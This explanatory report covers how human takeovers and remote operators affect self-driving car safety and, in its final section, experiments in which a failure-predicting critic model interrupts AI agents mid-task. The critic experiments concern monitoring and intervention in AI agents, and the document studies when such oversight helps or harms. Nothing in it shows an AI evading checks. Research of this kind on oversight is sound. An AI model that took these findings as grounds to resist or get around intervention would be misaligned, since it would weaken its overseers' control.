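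The model produces only one response to each situation, although real drivers vary and may be looking away at the critical moment. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might never have happened, and that some events simulated without a collision might have ended in one. The results also depend on judgement. When a car came the wrong way down a Waymo car's lane late at night, Waymo assumed that the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not react, so the simulation ended in a head-on crash at 29 mph.

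Another possible weakness is that Waymo uses its models of human behaviour only when the first comparison shows an overlap. If a nearby driver brakes because the test driver has swerved, the recording includes the braking, so the simulated car may pass through a gap that would not have existed without the takeover. The method would then miss a contact that the takeover had prevented.

### What the takeovers prevented

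The data cover 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat between January 2019 and September 2020. They reflect the software Waymo used then, which it has long since replaced.

Waymo's cars had 20 actual contacts, one of them without an operator. Another 27 disengagements led to contact only in simulation, so the operator seems to have prevented it. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had taken over beforehand and the simulation produced a moderately more severe collision, so the takeover had made the outcome milder. Schwall and colleagues count these two at their simulated severity, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

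| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of minor injury, airbag deployed | 3 | 5 |

Four of the simulated contacts are nearly the reverse of the Mountain View collision. In each, the Waymo car was slowing for a right turn, with its turn signal on, when another car tried to pass it on the right. In simulation the software made the turn and the cars collided, but on the road the test driver took over in time. In Mountain View the test driver failed to allow for a vehicle passing on the right, so neither the software nor the people supervising it handled this situation reliably.

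Operators took over in 29 cases in which the software would have collided, and they avoided contact in 27 (93%). This overstates the recovery rate because it leaves out 17 other contacts that happened with an operator on board. Including them lowers the rate to 27 of 46, or 59%. In 13 of those 17, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo car, and the operator could probably have done little about it.

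### The one-in-1,000 calculation

Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. The 29 disengagements with simulated contact were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 29,000 disengagements.

Let k be the share of disengagements in which the takeover itself causes a contact that the software would have avoided. The takeovers prevented 27 contacts, so with 29,000 disengagements they would have added contacts overall if

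k > 27/29,000 ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,000. If there were many more than 29,000 disengagements, the threshold is lower still. This is the break-even formula applied to a very low failure rate.

The figure needs qualification because Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated mode as a disengagement and say only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons. An operator who takes over to park at the end of a shift is unlikely to hit anyone, so most of the harm would come from hurried takeovers, which are much less common. Suppose only 300 of the 29,000 were hurried and these prevented all 27 contacts. They would then have to cause a contact 9% of the time to cancel their benefit. An operator who sees what looks like an emergency may therefore be right to take over even if the risk of causing a collision is far above one in 1,000.

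The severity of the collisions matters as well as their number. Waymo expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated contacts, and a takeover that puts a motorcyclist in hospital would outweigh several of these. But five of the simulated collisions would probably have set off an airbag. In the worst, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the impact was close to the next severity class. Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about the rate of more serious crashes, which could easily dominate the comparison.

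### Whether the Phoenix data include harmful takeovers

Completing the calculation requires the number of contacts that takeovers caused, which Schwall and colleagues do not give. The Mountain View collision is not in their data because it happened in another state and an earlier year. It is unclear whether the data would have included a similar crash in Phoenix.

The dataset covers contacts involving cars operating in an automated mode, with or without an operator, whereas a collision after a takeover happens under manual control. Waymo called the Mountain View crash "a manual collision" and ticked the box for conventional mode on the state's form. The Phoenix data do include two contacts that followed a takeover, so Waymo did not leave out every such collision, but in both cases the car would also have collided under the software's control.

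The Waymo car was not changing lanes in any of the 18 actual contacts, and in nearly all of them it was stopped, slowing gradually or travelling straight ahead. No contact, actual or simulated, involved a motorcyclist. So either no operator caused a collision by swerving in 6.1 million miles, or Waymo left such collisions off its list.

If there were no harmful takeovers among the 29,000 disengagements, the underlying rate is probably below about one in 10,000. That is far below the break-even point, and the operators' takeovers would clearly have been worthwhile. If Waymo left harmful takeovers out, its data can't be used to estimate k. Until the company clarifies this, it seems safest to treat the Phoenix figures as a measure of the benefit of takeovers and not of their harm. Waymo could resolve the question by listing every contact that followed a takeover and simulating each one without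 the takeover, as it did for Mountain View.

Even a favourable answer would not apply to ordinary drivers. Waymo chooses operators with good driving records, trains them in defensive driving and monitors them for drowsiness. Their only task is to watch the road and the car. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than a person driving in the usual way.

### Why Google's share was higher

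Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, reported 341 disengagements to California for 2014–2015. In its simulations, 13 of these (3.8%) would have led to contact. That share is at least 38 times the one in Phoenix.

Much of the difference probably comes from how disengagements were defined. California asked companies only about disengagements that involved a failure of the technology or a concern about safety, while the Phoenix count includes routine ones. Excluding routine disengagements greatly reduces the total but removes hardly any dangerous cases, so their share rises. If only 760 of the Phoenix disengagements had met the narrower definition, the same 29 contacts would also have made up 3.8%. The software, roads and simulation methods differed too, so the two percentages don't reliably show how much the technology improved.

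The narrower definition raises the break-even point by the same factor. Takeovers of the kind Google reported would have had to cause a contact nearly 4% of the time to cancel their benefit.

Favarò and colleagues' list of collisions also gives a rough indication of the harm. For this period, it includes two Google collisions that followed a manual disengagement, in February and August 2015. Even if the takeovers caused both, Google's drivers prevented 13 contacts and caused two. The numbers are small, Google ran the simulations, and a simulated contact can be less serious than a collision that a company has to report. Still, this comparison counts both benefit and harm, and it favours the test drivers by a wide margin.

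### Collisions soon after a disengagement

Researchers have also studied California's collision reports to see how often a crash followed a disengagement. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) breaks each report into a sequence of events, such as stopping, merging or disengaging. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) covers later crashes in San Francisco.

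| Study | Period | Crashes | After a disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favarò and colleagues | September 2014 – March 2017 | 26 | 6 (23%) |
| Alambeigi and colleagues | October 2014 – June 2019 | 114 | 18 (16%) |
| Song and colleagues | 2015–2019 | 168 | 41 (24%) |
| *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* | December 2019 – November 2022 | 145 | 26 (18%) |

Like other incident reports, collision reports leave out takeovers that prevented a crash and mix those that caused one with those that came too late to prevent one. These shares therefore don't measure how often takeovers cause harm.

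Song and colleagues classified 19 of the 41 disengagements they found as precautions by the operator and 16 as reactions to a reckless road user. Only one was an operator's error, and none came from a fault in the car's hardware or software. In 68% of cases, the collision was the next event after the disengagement, usually because another vehicle hit the test car. Many of these takeovers presumably came too late to affect the outcome, although an abrupt one could also surprise the driver behind. In about three cases, the test car moved to the right immediately after the disengagement, as the minivan did in Mountain View.

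Such crashes are easy to miss. Waymo's form for the Mountain View crash has only the box for conventional mode ticked, so a search for crashes in autonomous mode would miss it. Researchers have to find these cases by reading the narratives, and they may classify them differently. This may partly explain why Song and colleagues found 41 cases while Alambeigi and colleagues found 18 in an overlapping set of reports, though the longer period Song and colleagues covered must also explain some of the gap.

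Alambeigi and colleagues point out that most takeover research concerns requests from the automation, but drivers initiated most of the takeovers that preceded these crashes. Slow reactions do not seem to be the main problem for test drivers. In studies that Song and colleagues review, test drivers took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to take control after an alert, about a third of the average in simulator experiments.

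Song and colleagues also cite estimates that between 0.5% and 0.8% of reported disengagements led to a crash. These estimates aren't comparable with a break-even point of one in 1,000 (0.1%), because they use California's narrower definition of a disengagement and include crashes that would have happened anyway. Under California's definition, Google's data suggest a break-even point near 4%.

### California's latest figures and its new rules

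California had received 915 collision reports by 9 January 2026, according to California DMV (2026). The following month it published its latest disengagement data, which cover the year to 30 November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, gives the figures for three companies in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

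| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

In Phoenix in 2019, Waymo's vehicles had more than 29,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Waymo's California figure is about 90 times better, at least partly because the Phoenix count includes every routine disengagement.

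The California DMV does not require disengagement reports for driving under deployment permits. These permits cover commercial service, in which Waymo's cars may have remote staff to consult but no driver to take over. The DMV also excludes simulations and testing in other states, and says that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. A low count can mean that the software is good or that drivers are reluctant to intervene.

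The reports also can't show how many takeovers were necessary. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports for the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, some of them "out of an abundance of caution", a phrase Waymo also used about Mountain View. But companies gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports, far too few to separate useful takeovers from needless or harmful ones.

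In February 2026 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of other events, including system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking on faster roads. The state approved its new regulations on 28 April, as announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Depending on their permit, manufacturers must now report system failures, immobilisations and collisions, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

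These measures should make it easier to judge how the cars perform, but harder to judge how people supervise them. The driver in Mountain View took over as a precaution, with no system failure, and steered instead of braking. Under the measures proposed in February, the state would learn of that takeover only because it ended in a collision. If the right lane had been empty, there would probably be no record of it, and researchers need records of uneventful takeovers to work out how often a takeover does harm.

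## Remote operators of robotaxis at Tesla and Waymo

Unlike the test cars in Phoenix and Mountain View, a driverless robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel. When it gets stuck, help often comes from a remote operator, who may be in another state. Tesla allows its operators to drive the car at low speed, while Waymo allows them only to give advice. Both arrangements have led to dangerous mistakes.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

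SAE International's standard distinguishes remote driving, in which a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates, from remote assistance, in which the person gives the car information or advice while its software keeps driving. Remote driving is a takeover, followed by a handback when the software resumes driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*, compares remote assistance at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to a dispatcher advising human truckers. If the adviser never replies, the truck is supposed to do something safe on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

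Interiano was answering Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox replied that their staff do not drive the vehicles. Only Tesla said its staff sometimes do.

Advice can amount to an override. A Motional agent may suggest two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area, and if the car follows that suggestion instead of its own plan, the agent has corrected it without touching the controls. Approving the car's proposed plan is not an override, because the plan doesn't change.

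The line between advising and driving is also less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo says its car is always in charge of the driving task. Koopman objects in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. This seems right, since a remote agent who suggests a path around an obstacle has made a decision that a driver would normally make. The distinction between advising and driving is still useful, because a car that drives itself along the suggested path can brake for something the agent missed.

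### What a person at a screen lacks

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* lists delay, limited awareness of the surroundings and no physical feel for the vehicle as problems with driving over a mobile network. Unlike a driver in the seat, a remote driver can't lean forward to look past the hood or feel a tyre start to climb a curb, and has to rely on what the cameras show.

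Remote drivers also take over without context. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, its operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them to it. They therefore haven't seen the street the car came down. They resemble the simulator drivers who had been away from the task, except that they often have time to look around before moving a stationary car.

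Delay affects a remote driver twice, because the picture is already old when it reaches the screen and the driver's response takes more time to reach the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, gives figures for the delay in one direction.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
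| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | not given |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional, from car to agent | 300 ms | not given |
| Motional, from agent to car | 80 ms | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora | not given | not given |
| Tesla | not given | not given |

Tesla is the only company whose staff drive remotely, and one of the two that gave no figure for their delay. The Senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds. A car travels 1.7 metres in that time at 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving. If the remote driver then needed about 0.85 seconds to react, as test drivers did after an alert, the car would travel another 3.8 metres.

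Delays of this size matter much less when a remote agent only gives advice, provided that the car keeps watching the road itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) compares its network delay to the blink of an eye. Waymo puts the total response time at a matter of seconds, so most of the wait is for the agent to look at the scene and answer.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort, after options such as suggesting a different path or nudging the car a short distance forwards or backwards. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows remote driving so that an operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover it.

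The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Tesla at first withheld its crash descriptions as confidential. In May 2026 it released them for all 17 robotaxi crashes reported by then. A remote operator was driving the car in two of these crashes.

The earlier of the two crashes happened in Austin in July 2025, soon after Tesla opened its service there. According to the description quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*, the car had stopped on a street and would not move forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote driver took control, gradually sped up, turned towards the left side of the street, and drove over the curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according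 to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), a copy of Tesla's filing, says the remote driver took control of the stopped car and drove straight ahead. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping its left front fender and tyre. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither Austin car was carrying passengers.

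The Houston crash followed in May 2026. According to Tesla's description in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car was stopped on a dead-end residential road with no passenger. While remote staff were assisting it, it went onto a grassy slope. The operator kept trying to recover it and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The description doesn't specify whether the operator or the software steered the car onto the slope, but Tesla listed the driver as remote.

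*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counts five crashes under remote driving among 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Tesla's descriptions confirm the three above, but the total and the two later crashes rest on Motorhead's reading of the federal data. By Motorhead's count, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over in four of the five crashes, including the three above. The description of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover.

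The standard fields of these reports can be misleading. Motorhead found that Tesla marked the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a person was driving, according to the descriptions. The January report lists the driver or operator type as "None". This may partly reflect how the regulator looks at crashes. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents an NHTSA analysis of crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds. By Motorhead's count, two of the five reports mention the remote driver only in the written description. Waymo's report on the Mountain View collision likewise mentioned the takeover only in its written description.

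Delay is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the fence, the barricade and the stump were all stationary, and a driver who has seen a fence can stop short of it despite a lag of a third of a second. A poor view seems more likely, especially in the January crash, when it was presumably dark (the report gives the time as 03:44), and in Houston, where the stump was hidden, but none of the descriptions gives a cause. In both Austin crashes, the car was driven remotely even though someone sitting in it could see out of the windows.

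### Why the crashes give no rate of harm

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is expected because crash reports leave out successful takeovers. The same selection undermines Electrek's further conclusion that the Houston crash shows how badly remote rescues go, since many successful rescues could have gone unreported.

The published figures do not show how often Tesla's staff take control. Motorhead puts the distance covered by Tesla's fully driverless cars at nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, and three of the five crashes happened after that service began in January. If all three involved those cars, the figures fit very different rates of remote driving equally well. If staff drove remotely once every 100,000 miles, they did so about 20 times and crashed in 15% of cases. If they did so once every 1,000 miles, they drove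 remotely about 2,000 times and crashed in 0.15% of cases.

Tesla could settle this, since it says in its letter that it logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. But all seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey how often their staff intervene. He also asked them to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. Tesla did not answer that question in its letter of 26 March 2026, although two such crashes had happened by then.

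NHTSA's order covers only certain crashes. Even a complete list of crashes would probably leave out some of the harm, because a remote driver can block a junction or force a cyclist to swerve without causing a crash.

### The cost of leaving the car where it is

For most takeovers, it is hard to establish what would have happened without the takeover, but it is fairly simple when the car has stopped and cannot continue. If nobody had moved the cars in Austin and Houston, they would have stayed where they were and hit nothing, though another vehicle might have hit them. We can therefore attribute these collisions to the takeover with more confidence than we can the Mountain View collision, for which Waymo needed a simulation.

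A table of recoveries and disruptions would miss the harm. These trips had already failed when the cars got stuck, so they count as failures whether the remote operator leaves the car where it is or drives it into a fence. The decision rule for a single case has the same weakness. It assumes that a failed rescue does no more damage than leaving the system alone, which is wrong for a stationary car because the rescue can make it crash.

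A modified rule takes this into account. Let S be the cost of leaving the car until somebody reaches it, X the additional cost of a crash, and c the chance that remote driving causes one. Suppose that a successful remote drive avoids S entirely, and that a car which crashes still has to wait for recovery. Remote driving then has an expected cost of c·(S + X), and it is the better choice if

c < S/(S + X).

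If sending a technician costs $100 and a low-speed crash costs $1,000, remote driving is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 9% of attempts end in a crash. With five crashes, Tesla would meet this standard if its staff had driven remotely more than 55 times. The amounts are invented, but the result depends on the number of attempts, so the crash count alone does not seem to be an argument against remote driving. The amounts also leave out injuries, which would make a crash considerably more expensive.

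The harm a stranded car causes depends on where it is. The Houston car was empty and on a dead-end street, so waiting for a technician would probably have bothered few people. A car stopped in a freeway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. If S is ten times X, moving the car is the better choice under the rule even at a 90% chance of a crash.

School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* recounts that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo. A company that forbids remote driving avoids crashes like Tesla's but may leave more stranded cars for other people to move.

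Some newer cars will make it harder for people at the scene to help. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A police officer cannot simply get in and drive one out of the way. That strengthens the case for some way to move the car remotely, though not necessarily for letting a remote operator steer it freely at up to 10 mph.

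### Waymo's advisers

In a letter to Senator Markey dated 17 February 2026, Waymo said that its cars normally initiate contact with remote agents. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent trained for that kind of question. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control while the request is pending, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the agent answers.

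Waymo's software can reject a remote agent's answer. In one example Waymo gives, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited until the road was clear before taking it. The agent does not need to prevent collisions in real time, and the car is designed to pull over if it loses its connection.

Waymo has also built one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it has left the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Waymo's conditions for using it exclude dead-end residential streets like the one in Houston, though Electrek compares the tool to what happened there. The low speed does not rule out contact, since the Tesla in Houston was also moving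 at 2 mph.

Like Tesla, Waymo does not disclose how often its cars request help, but its other figures give an upper limit on how much they could be getting. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, which make over 400,000 paid trips a week. If all 70 were busy around the clock, they could spend an average of just under two minutes on each trip. That is too little time for them to be driving the cars for much of the trip, but an answer takes seconds, so they could still give advice several times per trip.

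TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it follows the industry's recommended practice for remote assistance. The audit is better evidence than Waymo's description alone, but it covered training and procedures and does not measure how often agents give wrong answers. Senator Markey asked each company for incidents in which remote staff had contributed to a crash or near miss. Motional reported none, and Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

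### The school bus in Austin

One wrong answer has become public. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a Waymo with nobody inside came towards a school bus that had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in this situation to stop and stay stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) sets out what followed. (The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.)

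The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same, but nobody crashed.

The NTSB's account is preliminary. Its investigation was still open in early September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause, so it is not known why the agent answered as they did. The Senator's office asks whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information, and whether the agent held a US driver's licence. A slow connection seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo's typical delay to its American centres is 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were out both before and after the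 answer. The lack of a US licence also seems unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and the agents without US licences are the ones abroad. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

It is also uncertain whether the agent's answer changed the outcome. Waymo's cars had often made this mistake without any known help from an agent. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled the software in December, saying that a fault had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. The car on 12 January might have driven on even if nobody had replied. But it had stopped correctly and was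 waiting, and it moved after the agent's answer. A "yes" would presumably have kept it there, so the agent at least missed a chance to prevent the error.

The case shows a limit to the safeguard that every company described to Senator Markey, which is that the car will ignore dangerous advice. The safeguard works well when the car has its own evidence against the advice, as it did with the cyclist in the suggested path. It is much weaker when the car requests help with something its software cannot determine. Here the software could not reliably tell that the bus's signals were on, so it had no firm basis for rejecting the agent's answer.

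### Comparing the two designs

When a Tesla operator drives a car remotely, the operator is the last safeguard. The software decides whether to grant access and limits speed and acceleration, but Tesla did not say in its letter that the software will brake for an obstacle in the operator's path. Any such braking did not prevent three collisions with stationary objects. Waymo's software makes the final decision about where the car goes, so an agent who suggests a path through a fence should have no effect, but an agent who gives a false answer about traffic signals can still affect what the car does.

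Errors also take effect at different speeds. A remote driver's bad steering moves the car within a fraction of a second, but the driver sees the result and can brake. Wrong advice takes longer to do harm because the car must first accept it and act on it. However, Waymo's agents return to the general pool once the car proceeds, so the person best placed to notice the mistake during that delay may already be dealing with another vehicle.

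Tesla's speed limit keeps most of the damage small. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 mph, and the crashes with known details caused minor injuries to one person and otherwise only property damage. A pedestrian hit in place of the barricade could have been hurt much more seriously. Waymo has no comparable cap on the harm from a wrong answer, because the car goes back to driving at normal speeds, and the limit on East Oltorf Street is 35 mph.

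The Waymo would still have tried to avoid a child it detected in front of the school bus, but it might not have stopped in time. On 23 January 2026, another Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Remote advice is not known to have played a part in that collision, but a stopped school bus can hide a child in the same way.

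Crash counts can't show which design is safer. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, as expected, since neither company drives its cars remotely. The Austin school bus case would not appear in a crash count. Investigators had footage of it because the bus carried cameras.

On the available evidence, Waymo's design seems better for suggestions about where to drive, since the car can check these against what its sensors detect. For questions of fact, Waymo could require more than one answer before the car does something dangerous. Suppose that passing an active school bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly behind an inactive one. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. If that chance starts at 50% and agents are wrong 1% of the time, a single "No" reduces it only to 1%. A second,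 independent "No" reduces it to about 0.01%, which is low enough. Two agents who look at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake, so the second should have a different camera view or a later image. Getting the second answer would keep the car behind the bus for a few more seconds.

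## Experiments that interrupt AI agents in the middle of a task

Because a software agent can repeat a task, experiments on agents can measure how often interruptions ruin a run as well as how often they save one. In one 2026 experiment, a model that predicted failures interrupted the agents and mostly did harm, but in another from the same year, messages written as if by the user saved far more runs than they ruined.

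### A critic that predicts failure

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's work so far and estimates the chance that the task will fail. They trained it on 7,636 recorded steps, each labelled with the final outcome of its task. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen sample from a failing run than to one from a successful run. Guessing would give 50%.

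The critic triggered an intervention when its estimated probability of failure was above 60%. A rollback undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A warning left the action in place but sent the agent a message that the action "may lead to task failure. Please reconsider your approach." Vasudev and colleagues tested each type of intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four variants. Each agent could take 15 actions per task and receive up to three interventions.

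The three benchmarks differ in difficulty. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, GAIA's assistant tasks involve web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores in text.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
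| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No variant raised any agent's success rate on HotPotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost 25.5 points on HotPotQA even with the best variant, and 30 points on GAIA. The other losses on GAIA are less certain, because 30 tasks with three runs each are too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 12 points. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, Qwen-3-8B gained 2.8 points with the best variant. The other two agents gained about a point at most, and some variants lowered their success rates by about as much.

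### Why an accurate critic did not prevent harm

The critic ranks steps well by risk (AUROC 0.94), but the number of false alarms also depends on its threshold. In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 on its own, but the critic triggered three interventions on 78. At least 36 of the 58 questions that the model had answered correctly alone were therefore interrupted three times. Qwen-3-8B answered 51% of the questions correctly when the critic chose the moments for rollbacks, and 49% when Vasudev and colleagues triggered them equally often at random, so the critic's timing was not clearly better than random.

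All the disruptions found came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded almost immediately. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. Its first answer was right, but the critic intervened and the agent started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With interventions, MiniMax-M2.1 gave no answer to 46.1% of the HotPotQA questions, compared with 3.3% without them.

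The same push to keep researching helped when an agent's first guess was wrong. One agent had named Nick Carter as the singer with more solo albums, but after the critic intervened, it looked further and correctly switched to Brady Seals. The interventions seem to have made the agents doubt what they had just done, whether or not it was right.

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the gain from predicting failures perfectly, by counting interventions only in runs that would otherwise fail. This oracle analysis keeps all the recoveries and removes all the disruptions. On HotPotQA with recalibrated rollbacks, the gain would have been 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Subtracting the actual net change from each gain gives the disruptions, and the recovery rate r and disruption rate d can then be calculated.

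| Agent | r | d | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 15.8% | 9.0% | 36% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 17.5% | 49% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11.1% | 46.1% | 81% | 36% |

Better prediction can reduce d, but it does little to raise r, which is below 20% for all three agents. Runs seldom recovered after a correct alarm, probably because the alarm gave the agent no information about what was wrong.

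The disruption rate varies fivefold between agents that received the same kind of intervention. Vasudev and colleagues partly attribute this to recalibration, which cut GLM-4.7's interventions from 2.5 to 0.7 per task but left MiniMax-M2.1's at 2.7. Recalibration can't be the main reason, because without it GLM-4.7 received nearly as many interventions as MiniMax-M2.1 and, when those interventions were rollbacks, still succeeded as often as it did undisturbed. Some agents evidently tolerate needless interruptions much better than others.

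Running each question twice and keeping the better attempt would have gained 11.0 points for Qwen-3-8B and MiniMax-M2.1 and 6.7 for GLM-4.7. This beats even perfectly targeted rollbacks, but it requires a way to recognise the better attempt. The critic was poor at this in a small trial, choosing correctly in 7 of 11 contested cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. An agent that acts in the outside world also can't always make a second attempt from the same starting point.

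The result for two attempts also shows how much chance contributes to r and d. If a second undisturbed attempt rescues 11 questions in 100, the 7.7 recoveries under rollback may have nothing to do with the critic. A silent version of the warning, which added no text and should have changed nothing, scored 52% with Qwen-3-8B against the 57% baseline. Differences of a few points on HotPotQA are therefore weak evidence, though chance can't plausibly explain MiniMax-M2.1's loss of 25 points.

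### A pilot of 50 tasks

Because r and d vary so much, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them before deploying an intervention. A developer would run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimate r, d and the failure rate, and deploy the intervention only if the failure rate exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin.

Their own pilot used 50 ALFWorld tasks and Qwen-3-8B. It found r of about 12% and d of about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was

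0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%.

The agent failed about 89% of the time, just above this level. The expected change was therefore

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045,

or a gain of about 4.5 points. The pilot itself showed a gain of 4.7 points, but this is no test of the formula, which only rearranges figures from the same runs.

The evaluation on 202 tasks is a better test. Qwen-3-8B failed 94% of them, so the pilot's r and d imply a gain of about 8 points. All four variants did improve, but only by 1.1 to 2.8 points, far less than predicted.

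This is unsurprising because there were few successes to disrupt. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 runs, three per task, of which the agent completed 16 on its own. If those counts are right, d is estimated from 9 disruptions in 16 runs, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters.

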